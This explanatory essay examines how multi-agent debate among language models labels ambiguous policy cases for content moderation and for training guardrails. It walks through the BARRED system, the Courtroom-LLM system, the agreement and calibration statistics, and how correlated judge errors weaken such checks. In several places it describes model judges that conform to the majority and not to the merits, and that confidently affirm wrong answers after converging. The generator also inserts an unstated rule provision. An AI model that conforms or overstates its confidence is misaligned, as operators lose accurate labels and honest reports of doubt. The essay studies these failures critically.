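# Settling ambiguous policy judgements by debate among language models, and how reliable the labels are

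## What makes a policy judgement ambiguous and how language models debate it

A policy is a written rule, or set of rules, about what content or behaviour an operator allows. Social media companies have policies for posts, marketplaces for listings, and AI developers for the answers their models give. Applying a policy to a single case produces a verdict, such as "violates" or "allowed", which is called the case's label. People use labels to decide whether to take down posts, to score models in tests, and to train guardrails, which are classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs against a policy.

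People used to supply nearly all of these labels, but language models now supply many of them. A model acting as a judge receives the policy and the case in its prompt and answers with a label. This is harder for ambiguous cases, on which careful judges who know the policy give different labels. For those cases, some systems run a multi-agent debate, in which several model instances (the agents) see one another's answers or arguments and may revise their own. The system then records the outcome as the label, which may be correct or may only reflect that the agents stopped disagreeing.

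In an invented case, a marketplace's whole weapons policy is "No weapons." A seller lists a letter opener that a soldier made from a bayonet in 1918, with one photograph and one line of text: "Solid steel, lovely on a desk." One model instance labels the listing "violates" because a bayonet with a new handle is still a bayonet, while another labels it "allowed" because people use it to open letters.

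Models already make such judgements at very large scale. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises Financial Times reporting that language models had already replaced roughly half of the company's human review requests in 2025. In November employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook for all enforcement, human and automated together, so roughly nine actions in a hundred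 were wrong by the company's own count. In October the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions, opened a consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), that invites advice on how to audit such systems and when to pass a case to a person.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two judges can disagree about the letter opener for different reasons, and the reason determines whether arguing about it will help. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish error (a labeller's slip), impossibility (missing context), ambiguity (a vague rule) and subjectivity (a difference of values). According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues had drawn nearly the same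 division in 2023.

The simplest case is a slip. For example, a labeller near the end of a shift sees "bayonet" in the title and clicks "violates" without opening the photograph. Interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that such errors came mostly from fatigue, or from shortcuts like judging by keywords. A correct label exists, and a labeller who looks again will usually find it. Debate should work best on slips, because one agent can point out a detail the other overlooked, which gives the other a good reason to change its answer.

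Now suppose the policy is more exact and bans blades longer than 10 cm, but nothing in the photograph shows the scale. Measuring the blade would settle the correct label, but arguing over the listing can't. Labellers tend to guess. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments online, describes raters who have to infer the missing background and infer it differently. It also cites an experiment in which judgements of most comments changed once raters saw the context. Agents can guess too. If three of them all assume the blade is 12 cm long, they will agree on the label, but their agreement is no evidence of its actual length. The useful output is a question to the seller about the length of the blade.

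The original policy, "No weapons", has a different fault. Everyone may know that the object is a 1917 bayonet with 9 cm of dull steel left on it and still disagree, because the rule doesn't specify whether to judge an object by its origin or its present use. The owner of the policy can settle this by choosing a reading and writing it down. Until then, whether a correct label exists depends on the rest of the material. If the marketplace's list of permitted goods includes lamps made from shell casings, judging by present use fits the policy better, and a debate might reach that reading if an agent brings up the lamps. If the text, examples and past rulings favour neither reading, the agents will be making a rule rather than discovering one, and a second run of the same debate could produce the opposite rule.

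Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for this defect in the instructions. In the broader sense, a case is ambiguous when careful judges disagree about it, and missing context or differing values can also cause that disagreement.

Values enter if the marketplace has another rule, against items "disrespectful to the victims of war". One labeller sees the letter opener as an act of remembrance by the man who made it. Another sees a desk ornament made out of a tool for killing people. Neither has slipped, both know all the facts, and a longer definition of "disrespectful" may only move the quarrel to the words of the definition. People differ in this way about hate speech as well. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022)

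OpenAI researchers accept that labellers' backgrounds and values shape what they call toxic, and they cite Ovesdotter Alm's argument that a single true label for a subjective task is neither possible nor necessary. The marketplace is still entitled to decide whose judgement counts, but the label then records that decision, and there was no earlier fact for it to match.

Harvey and colleagues add a fifth source, identity, which applies when it matters who does the labelling. If the task is to record what people prefer, a model's answer is unsuitable even if it looks sensible.

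Confusing these sources causes harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of labellers, when disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or inadequate data. One simple check is to give the same labeller the same case twice, which for a model takes one more call. A labeller who changes their answer has probably made at least one mistake, while two who disagree but each repeat their own answer probably differ over the rule or over values. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 report such a check.

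A debate, on the other hand, can return a label in all of these situations, and the label looks the same each time.

### Three forms of debate

In the form of debate that most later work builds on, copies of a model revise their answers after reading one another's. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave several copies the same question, which each answered alone. Their program then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response. Each such pass is called a round, and the program can run more than one. In the marketplace, three copies would each label the letter opener and give a reason, read the other two reasons, and label it again.

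Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, with a version of GPT-3.5 now several generations old. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67% right, a majority vote of three independent agents got 69%, and the debate got 82%. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

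It is unclear how much of this applies to policy judgements. An agent that finds a mistake in another's sum can show the mistake, and the second agent can check it. In a December 2025 paper summarised by the trade publication PPC Land, Meta's moderation researchers noted that programmers can test their code with compilers, but no "safety compiler" exists to test a chain of reasoning about a policy. An agent that changes its answer from "allowed" to "violates" may have seen a better argument, or it may have conformed, meaning that it changed its answer because the other agents had a different one.

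In a second form of debate, an advocate argues before a panel of judges. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses this form to check invented examples for training guardrails. The advocate receives a case, a proposed label and a written justification, and defends that label whatever the judges reply. The judges assess the case and the advocate's argument separately, and may change their assessments over several rounds. The case passes if, after any round, every judge gives the advocate's label. Otherwise the system uses the judges' objections to rewrite the case and tries again, discarding the case if it still fails after a fixed number of attempts.

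Suppose the advocate labels the letter opener "allowed" and one of the three judges disagrees. The procedure has then failed to confirm "allowed", which does not establish "violates". Mazza and Levi can discard such a case because they need clean examples and can generate more, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with the seller's listing.

In the remaining form, two debaters argue opposite sides before one judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 as a way to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI systems. As Du and colleagues describe that proposal, agents take turns arguing and humans assess the debate. A language model can also be the judge. The program assigns "violates" to one debater and "allowed" to the other, whatever either would answer by itself. Each debater makes an opening argument and then replies to its opponent. The judge, which takes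 no part in the argument, reads the exchange and rules.

Assigning sides prevents debaters from conforming, because they cannot switch. But the judge then learns nothing from their persistence, since both have to persist. The judge also gets an argument for each label even when one label is clearly wrong, which could make an easy listing look hard. The reliability of the labels therefore depends heavily on whether the judge can tell a good argument from one that is merely fluent.

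Debates also end in different ways, and the ending affects what the label means:

- Under a consensus rule the debate stops when all agents give the same label. This may never happen. Du and colleagues note that nothing guarantees convergence, although in practice their agents nearly always converged.
- A vote takes the most common label after the last round. It yields a label from a divided group, but a two-to-one split looks just like unanimity unless somebody stores the count.
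- A judge's ruling yields a label even when the debaters have not moved at all.
- A fixed number of rounds limits the cost, and the system then still needs a vote or a ruling if the agents disagree. In the arithmetic experiments, rounds beyond the fourth made little difference.

Unresolved disagreement is useful if the operator records it. When three agents still disagree about the letter opener after four rounds, the marketplace has a reason to send the listing to a person or rewrite the rule.

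### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

Researchers measure accuracy as the share of labels that match reference labels, which are usually made by people. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a commercial version of this comparison, in which the company checks a system's decisions against those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Such reviewers take time to train. In the workflow PPC Land describes, policy teams first label several hundred examples, and expert reviewers then train for about two months.

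Reviewers' labels depend on how they are trained. The measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% between two quarters of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. So when a rule is vague, 90% accuracy means matching one group's reading of the rule, at one time, in 90% of cases.

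Often no reference labels exist, and researchers measure agreement between labellers instead. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Two judges who wave nearly everything through will agree most of the time without looking at the listings. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

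A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. Suppose that two judges label 100 listings as follows.

| | Judge B: allowed | Judge B: violates | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge A: allowed | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Judge A: violates | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 + 12 = 92 of the 100 listings, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each judge uses "allowed" 84% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would choose "allowed" with probability 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.706 and "violates" with probability 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026. Chance agreement is the sum of these probabilities, which is 0.731 when added before rounding. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731), or 0.70.

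That calculation does not use the reference labels. Suppose first that the judges are right about all 92 listings on which they agree, and that the eight on which they split are allowed. Each judge then has an accuracy of 96%. Now suppose that both judges take "weapons" to include anything made from a weapon, while the marketplace means only things that still work as weapons. Nine of the twelve listings that both labelled "violates" are letter openers, lamps and similar items, which the marketplace allows. Kappa is still 0.70, because the judges' labels have not changed. But only three of the sixteen listings that each judge would remove violate the policy, and each judge's accuracy falls to 87%. A judge that labelled every listing "allowed" without reading it would be 97% accurate.

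Debating the eight split listings could improve these numbers without correcting the main fault, which is the nine mistakes the judges share. If the judges settle all eight, observed agreement reaches 100% and kappa reaches 1, but accuracy reaches only 91% even if they settle every one correctly. Harvey and colleagues note that human labellers may agree while misinterpreting a concept in the same way. Copies of one model seem at least as prone to this, since they share the same training. Du and colleagues also found that when all copies gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it.

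Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the labels are right. If a judge attaches 90% confidence to fifty labels and forty-five match the reference labels, it is well calibrated at that level. If a debate then raises its confidence to 99% and the same forty-five are right, its calibration has got worse although its accuracy hasn't changed. When ten careful reviewers split six to four on a listing, a judge that chooses the majority label should be about 60% confident of matching a reviewer picked at random. A panel of agents that unanimously chose that label with 99% confidence would be badly overconfident of matching that reviewer.

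Language models can report high confidence in a judgement even when repeated runs disagree. Du and colleagues found that when copies of a model gave different answers to the same question, each copy still reported high confidence in its own. When debates converged on a wrong answer, the agents would confidently affirm it. Meta's researchers found a related problem in the probabilities a model assigns to its labels, according to PPC Land. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning often already contains the verdict, so the probability of the final label lands close to 0 or 1. To address this, they sampled several separate chains of reasoning for each case and averaged the results, which gives a middling score to cases where the chains disagree.

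## Debate as a check on synthetic training labels: the BARRED system

A company that wants a guardrail for its own policy usually has the policy written but hardly any labelled cases. Paying people to label a thousand conversations is slow, and having a large model check every message against the policy adds cost and delay. BARRED, a system by Mazza and Levi, has a language model write both the cases and their labels, then trains a small model on them.

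The weak point of synthetic training data is its labels. A model asked to write a case for a given label sometimes writes one that doesn't fit it, and the small model trained on that case then learns the mistake. BARRED uses debate to catch such cases before training.

### From a policy to a labelled case

The operator supplies a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, ten to thirty in the experiments. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, then does all the writing and judging. It first lists ways in which cases under the policy can differ, which Mazza and Levi call dimensions. For a rule about customers who repeat themselves, one dimension might be how the wording changes from one message to the next. The program removes near-duplicates, and the model then lists specific forms that each dimension can take, with a probability for each. Asking a model for a range of options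 at once produces less typical examples than asking for one at a time. Accuracy rose as Mazza and Levi used more of these forms, quickly at first and then slowly.

Before each case is written, the program picks a dimension, one of its forms and a label at random. The generator then writes a case to match the label and gives its reasons. It is prompted to write "a challenging boundary case, rather than a trivial one", because a classifier learns most from cases near the boundary.

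The case then goes to the advocate and the panel, here two judges with opposite personas. One favours recall, catching as many true instances as possible even if that produces some false alarms. The other is strict and favours precision, flagging only what clearly qualifies. In the opening round each judge sees only the policy and the case, because the prompt for that round has no field for the advocate's argument. If either judge's label differs from the advocate's, both judges read what the other agents wrote and answer once more. Their prompt includes a warning not to accept the others' arguments automatically.

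The judges also state their confidence, but only their labels count towards the unanimity that BARRED requires. When the generator rewrites a rejected case, it keeps the same dimension, form and label, and the new version goes through its own debate.

Mazza and Levi don't discuss one consequence of these rules, which is that BARRED's debate is a more permissive check than a single vote by two judges who never read each other's reasons. A case that both judges accept in the opening round goes straight into the training set, so the judges only discuss cases that have already failed such a vote. Discussion can therefore add cases to the training set but not remove them. Any gain in label quality has to come from accepting the right cases after discussion, or from objections that lead to better rewrites.

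### Two answers about health

One of the tasks is to detect whether an answer contains health advice. Mazza and Levi print a debate about an answer to a user who asked what a vaccine adjuvant is and how it works in flu vaccines. The answer explains that adjuvants strengthen the immune response and names several, including aluminium salts. The advocate's label is "no health advice".

The lenient judge labels it health advice, arguing that a lenient view of borderline cases calls for that label. The strict judge disagrees because the answer doesn't recommend that the user do anything. When the agents read one another's messages, the advocate repeats its argument word for word. The strict judge adds that the lenient judge is treating any health-related information as advice. The lenient judge then changes its label, arguing that advice normally tells somebody what to do, and the case passes.

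Most people would probably accept that outcome, but the transcript fits persuasion and conformity equally well as explanations for why the judge changed its answer. Its opening label rested only on its persona, so a better reading of "advice" may well have persuaded it. But it also wrote that "both other agents" had argued the opposite. A lone dissenter is always outnumbered two to one in this setup, because the advocate sides with the other judge.

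In another printed case, a user asks about the types of infectious conjunctivitis and their treatment. The answer omits treatment and describes symptoms: bacterial infection often affects both eyes and produces a thick discharge, viral infection usually starts in one eye with a watery discharge, and newborns may have swollen eyelids. The advocate again labels it "no health advice". One judge objects that a reader could use these differences to make a decision about their health, while the other sees no advice. Neither judge changes their verdict, and the case fails.

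The generator then rewrites the answer, and the new version is clearly not advice. It explains which tissue conjunctivitis affects and names the same three types, but leaves out all the symptoms.

But the judges had disagreed about whether a list of symptoms that lets a reader tell one infection from another counts as advice, not about that answer. The system never settles this question, because it keeps the label fixed and changes the case until the label fits. A marketplace would do the same if it replaced the bayonet letter opener with a brass one and labelled that "allowed". The finished guardrail will have to classify symptom lists in real use, and training on this case won't help it do so.

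The two debates also used different tests for advice. The adjuvant debate ended on the test that advice tells somebody what to do, and the symptom list isn't advice by that test either. The objecting judge in the conjunctivitis debate used a broader test, whether the information could influence a health decision. The adjuvant answer might count as advice under that test, since a person choosing between flu vaccines could use it. Each debate starts from the policy with no record of how earlier judges read it, so nothing keeps the readings consistent.

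Rewriting also gives the objecting judge too much influence, because the generator revises the case to satisfy the judge whether or not the objection was sound. When the judge has misread the policy, the new case avoids the feature that would have revealed the mistake.

### Slips, facts and a gap in a rule

Rewriting works much better when the generator has made an obvious mistake. In one case, the generator had to write a conversation that obeys a rule against disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees, but it wrote one in which the agent gives out the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the case twice. In the new version, the agent refuses and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead, which makes a good boundary case because the rule permits those coordinates. A single judge reading the original once would have been enough to reject it, without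 any discussion.

In the best exchange, a checkable fact seems to decide the matter. The judges had to decide whether a research plan written by an AI agent followed its instructions, one of which was to use only the tools on a list. The plan relied on the MediaWiki API, a programming interface for fetching data from Wikipedia, which was not on the list. One judge accepted the plan at first, but after the other pointed out the unlisted tool, both rejected it. This is what debate is supposed to do, but it didn't affect the training set, because a one-one split would also have kept the plan out.

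In one case from a betting site, the rule has a real gap. The agent must send a particular message "if a user repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". A customer asks whether adding more legs to a parlay (a combined bet that wins only if every part wins) increases the payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, then whether removing legs decreases it. These might be three versions of one question or three different questions. The two judges disagreed. After reading each other's reasons, each switched to the other's label, so they still disagreed. The final count alone would not show that either judge had changed its label.

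The generator had settled the question before any judge saw the case. The form of the dimension it was working from said that swaps to a word of opposite meaning "should not count as repeats". This provision is not in the rule. GPT-5-mini had added it while listing ways for cases to vary, and the operator would find it only by reading the intermediate output. The rewrite then replaced one of the three questions with one about cashing out early, so the finished case no longer tested the provision.

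### How the trained guardrails scored

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 cases for each of four tasks: repeated messages, employee privacy, research plans and health advice. They used these cases to fine-tune GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. They compared the fine-tuned models with general models given only the policy in a prompt, and with two generic guardrails, OpenAI's OSS-Safeguard-20B and the smaller Glider. Each cell below gives accuracy on the human test set, then on the synthetic one.

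| Model | Health advice | Plans | Privacy | Repetition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.73 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
| OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.86 |
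| Glider | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BARRED | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BARRED | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, BARRED | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.93 |

The training works. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model performs at about chance on three of the four human test sets before training and scores 0.85 or better on all four afterward. The trained GPT-4.1-nano matches or beats every other model in every column.

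Mazza and Levi also write that their 14B model surpasses frontier models, which overstates the results. On the human sets, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead of it on repetition and privacy and level with it on plans. The trained GPT-4.1-nano does lead GPT-5-mini on repetition, but by two points on 158 conversations, or about three conversations. On those three tasks, the small models have roughly caught up with the model that wrote and judged their training data, which is useful because they are much cheaper to run.

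Health advice is the exception. GPT-5-mini scores only 0.73 on the human-labelled test, while a model trained on labels that GPT-5-mini approved scores 0.89. One possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini applies a different definition of "health advice" from the people who labelled the benchmark, and that the filter removes most of the cases where the difference matters, because a lenient and a strict judge rarely agree on them. The untrained GPT-4.1-nano already scored 0.80, so its definition may also have been closer to theirs from the start. Mazza and Levi don't break down the errors, so this is a guess.

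Only one of the human test sets, the 200 health cases, came whole from an outside collection. Mazza and Levi took 34 of the 158 repetition conversations and 22 of the 112 privacy conversations from an existing benchmark, and added the rest with human labels. For the plans, they started from samples that all had the same fault, a missing end marker. They restored the marker, used 82 of the repaired plans as valid examples, and had an annotator introduce different faults to make 82 invalid ones. Deliberately introduced faults are likely to be clear, and every test case has a single reference label, so these scores show little about cases on which careful people disagree.

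The synthetic test sets, of 114 to 124 cases each, share more with the training data. A similar pipeline produced them from different starting examples and dimensions, and a human annotator verified the labels. If this pipeline handled split cases as the training pipeline did, it rewrote or dropped the most contested ones before the annotator saw them. With only one annotator, agreement between annotators can't be measured. On health advice, GPT-5-mini itself scores 0.73 on the human cases and 0.94 on the synthetic ones, which suggests that the synthetic cases are easier or that they follow GPT-5-mini's reading of the policy.

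Mazza and Levi don't report how many labels the annotator overturned. That count would matter more than any of these scores, because it would directly estimate how many wrong labels survive the debate.

Mazza and Levi both work for Plurai, which sells custom guardrails, and Levi is one of its founders. Plurai's launch notice on Product Hunt says the product is built on BARRED and advertises over 43% fewer failures than GPT-5 as a judge. The paper doesn't include that figure, and it tests GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5. A reader commenting on the notice asked how debate can establish ground truth with no known failures to start from. Plurai replied that agents test the candidate cases "until there's strong agreement", which explains when the debate stops but not whether the agreed label is right. AI Founders' *Plurai Wants Your Agent to Crash in Simulation First* (2026) reports that the company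 raised $13 million in November, and cautions that all its performance figures are its own. None of this makes the experiments wrong, and others can check the results because the code and test data are public. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026.

### What the ablation can't separate

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. To test debate this way, Mazza and Levi trained one model on debated data, another on the generator's raw output, and a third on cases that a single model had criticised and revised (self-refinement).

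| Check on the training data | Human test set | Synthetic test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate (BARRED) | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-refinement | 0.53 | 0.65 |

A gap as large as 27 points shows that checking the labels is worthwhile, and self-refinement is no substitute. Mazza and Levi suggest that a single model without opposition reinforces its own first judgement.

They don't name the task or the model behind these numbers. No row of the main results has 0.85 on human data and 0.99 on synthetic data. The closest is the 14B Qwen model on health advice, with 0.85 and 0.98. If they used that combination, training on unchecked data left the model slightly worse than no training, since the untrained model scores 0.60 and 0.72. Testing four tasks would also have been much better than testing one, because the generator's errors may be far more common for some policies than for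 others, and the value of a check depends on how many errors there are to catch.

The comparison also changes several things at once. BARRED's judges assess a case without seeing the intended label, whereas a self-refining model reviews what it has just written. The judges have opposite personas, and they can reject a case and give the generator specific objections to work from. They also discuss the case with each other. Any of these differences could account for much of the 27 points, and two judges voting separately could have all of them except the discussion.

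The ablation has no such arm, which matters because the discussion probably affected a small part of the data. Mazza and Levi analysed 1,350 debates from the research-plan task and found that in close to 70% of them, both judges accepted the label before reading anyone's argument. The remaining debates, over 30%, include those in which both judges rejected the label from the start, those in which they stayed split, and those in which one persuaded the other.

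If these 1,350 debates were the whole run that produced the task's 1,000 training cases, then 350 ended in rejection. Over 30% of the debates, or more than 405, went past the opening round, so at least 55 or so of those must have ended in acceptance. On that assumption, discussion saved roughly 5% or more of the training set from rejection, and a two-judge vote would have accepted nearly all the rest.

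The missing arm would therefore take little effort to run. Somebody with the debate records could replace the rescued cases with cases that passed immediately, then train the model again. If accuracy stayed at 0.85, filtering would explain the result. If it fell, the rescued cases would justify the extra round, perhaps because they lie closest to the policy's boundary.

Other work does make this comparison. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* that the consensus of a debate is a better training signal than a one-round majority vote, although their tasks are mostly mathematics, where one agent can check another's steps. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.57 without debate and 0.73 with three rounds for judging unsafe replies. These results make it plausible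 that discussion helps in BARRED too, but they don't show how much, because BARRED's discussion starts only after a vote has failed.

### How many wrong labels get past two judges

How well a two-judge filter works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. For illustration, suppose that 30% of the generator's labels are wrong, there are only two possible labels, and each judge errs on 15% of cases whether or not the proposed label is right. The filter passes a wrong label only if both judges err on it, and a correct label only if neither does.

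If their errors are independent, both judges err with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and neither errs with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The share of wrong labels among the accepted ones is

(0.30 × 0.0225) / (0.30 × 0.0225 + 0.70 × 0.7225) = 0.00675 / 0.5125 = 1.3%

Now suppose that the judges err on exactly the same cases. Both err with probability 0.15 and neither errs with probability 0.85, so the share is

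(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.045 / 0.64 = 7.0%

That is also the figure for one judge alone, so a second judge with identical errors doubles the cost of judging without catching any more mistakes. The filter also looks more productive, because it accepts 640 of every 1,000 cases, whereas two independent judges would accept about 512.

Real judges' errors are partly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation among nine language models from seven makers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of a hundred people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means identical errors. For pairs from the same maker, it was about 0.44. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong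 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

With a correlation of 0.44, the chance that both judges err rises from 0.0225 to 0.0786. The invented filter would then produce the following results for every 1,000 proposed cases.

| Judges' errors | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 7 | 506 | 1.3% |
| Correlated at 0.44 | 24 | 545 | 4.1% |
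| Identical | 45 | 595 | 7.0% |

BARRED's judges are copies of one model, so they have more in common than two different models from the same maker. They also reason before they answer, and when Kohli had the nine models do that, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

The judges' opposite personas may make their errors less correlated, because the lenient judge is more likely to err on cases that contain no advice and the strict judge on cases that do. If their errors never fell on the same case, no wrong label would pass. Kohli mentions that personas could change the correlation but did not test them. The effect of personas is limited, since they change only how readily a judge says yes. If GPT-5-mini misunderstands what a policy means by "advice", both judges will probably share the misunderstanding, and the generator, which is also GPT-5-mini, will write its cases around it.

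The calculation so far leaves out discussion. Independent judges disagree on 255 of every 1,000 cases, and about 76 of those have wrong labels. If discussion always led to the correct answer, the filter would accept about 178 more correctly labelled cases, and the share of wrong labels would drop to 1.0%. If the dissenting judge always gave in to the advocate and the other judge, all 255 would pass, and 10.8% of the accepted labels would be wrong, which is worse than using a single judge. If dissenters gave in half the time, regardless of who was right, the share would be 7.0%, the same as with a single judge.

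An operator can find out which of these is closest for its own policy by having two people label a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the advocate's label. The operator would then compare the error rates for cases that passed at once and cases that passed only after discussion. A much higher rate in the second group would mean that judges were giving in to wrong labels. The two people would also disagree on some cases, and for those the operator has to write a clearer policy.

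## Debaters assigned opposite sides of an ambiguous text

BARRED's advocate defends the label that the generator started from, and no agent has to defend the other one. If both judges accept the label at first sight, nobody argues against it. The same can happen in debates where agents aren't assigned a side. If three copies of a model all label the bayonet letter opener "allowed", none of them argues for the other label, although a careful person might hesitate.

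Assigning sides closes this gap because the judge always reads a case for the less obvious label before ruling. *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (2026) gives an example from a task in which models label parts of an argumentative text as claims or premises. Models working alone often labelled one sentence a premise because it looked like supporting evidence. In the debate, one agent defended "premise" and its opponent had to argue for a better label. The opponent pointed out that the sentence was a core economic argument for the text's main thesis, and that later sentences tried to refute it. The judge ruled for the opponent. This is the result designers hope for, though one chosen example can't show how often it happens.

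The framing of a prompt also affects what a model finds. When a prompt only asks whether a summary is faithful to its source, models miss many errors, and fluent writing often misleads them. When the prompt says that the summary is unfaithful, they can produce correct objections that they missed before. Presumably they can also produce objections to a faithful summary, so another debater has to argue that the summary is faithful.

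### A courtroom with one-sentence arguments

*Courtroom-LLM* (Jung and Jung, 2025) applied this idea to ambiguous text in general. GPT-4o reads the text and proposes the two most likely labels. The program randomly gives one label to a "prosecutor" and the other to an "attorney", both played by Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Each writes an argument for its label. Up to five judges then read the text, both arguments and some precedents, which are similar texts with their correct labels and a reason for each label.

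The judges either rule separately and vote, or rule in turn, each reading the earlier rulings. When they rule in turn, the last ruling seems to stand. In one printed case, five judges ruling in turn on whether one text follows from another answered no, no, yes, no and yes. The system's output was "yes", which was correct, whereas a majority vote on the same rulings would have given "no".

The procedure involves very little debate, despite its courtroom vocabulary. The printed prompt calls for a single sentence from each side, and neither side reads what the other wrote.

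In another printed case, a debater's failure to find an argument for its assigned label was informative. The text describes Helena Sukova as a former professional tennis player, and the question is whether it supports or contradicts the statement that she enjoyed attending professional football games. It does neither, so the correct label is "neutral". A single model answered "contradiction", as did all five models in an independent vote. In the courtroom, the debater assigned "contradiction" wrote that the text could neither support nor refute the statement, which is practically the definition of "neutral". Three of the five separate judges then ruled "neutral". A debater that put more weight on winning might have made up an argument.

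Jung and Jung tested the system on five public datasets, none of which involves a policy. In RTE and ANLI, a model decides whether one text follows from another. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in Emotion, it gives short messages one of six labels, such as anger or joy. Jung and Jung used 277 items from RTE and 500 from each of the other datasets. The table gives accuracy for a single model, a vote of several independent models, and the courtroom with judges ruling in turn.

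| Judge model and method | RTE | BoolQ | QNLI | ANLI | Emotion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, no examples: single | 0.661 | 0.794 | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.198 |
| vote | 0.632 | 0.834 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.224 |
| courtroom | 0.744 | 0.654 | 0.828 | 0.686 | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o, one example: single | 0.603 | 0.718 | 0.724 | 0.582 | 0.204 |
| vote | 0.567 | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.594 | 0.176 |
| courtroom | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.874 | 0.676 | 0.572 |
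| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one example: single | 0.722 | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.580 | 0.220 |
| vote | 0.733 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.626 | 0.218 |
| courtroom | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.564 | 0.482 |

Jung and Jung's own results contradict their claim that the courtroom consistently outperformed majority voting across all models. With GPT-4o as judge and one example, the courtroom wins on every dataset, and these are the results they feature. With Gemini as judge, it loses on four of the five datasets, by more than 11 points on three of them.

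Part of the GPT-4o result also comes from weak baselines. Giving GPT-4o an example made the single model and voting worse on most datasets but made the courtroom better on most. When each method gets the number of examples that suits it best, the courtroom still wins clearly on RTE and QNLI, but voting wins on BoolQ (0.834 against 0.818) and ANLI (0.760 against 0.692).

The runs without examples presumably had no precedents either, so they come closest to testing the arguments alone. On BoolQ, GPT-4o scored 0.794 by itself and 0.654 after reading two arguments. Adding a precedent raised the courtroom setup's score to 0.806. The arguments seem to have lowered the score there, and the precedents seem to have made up the loss.

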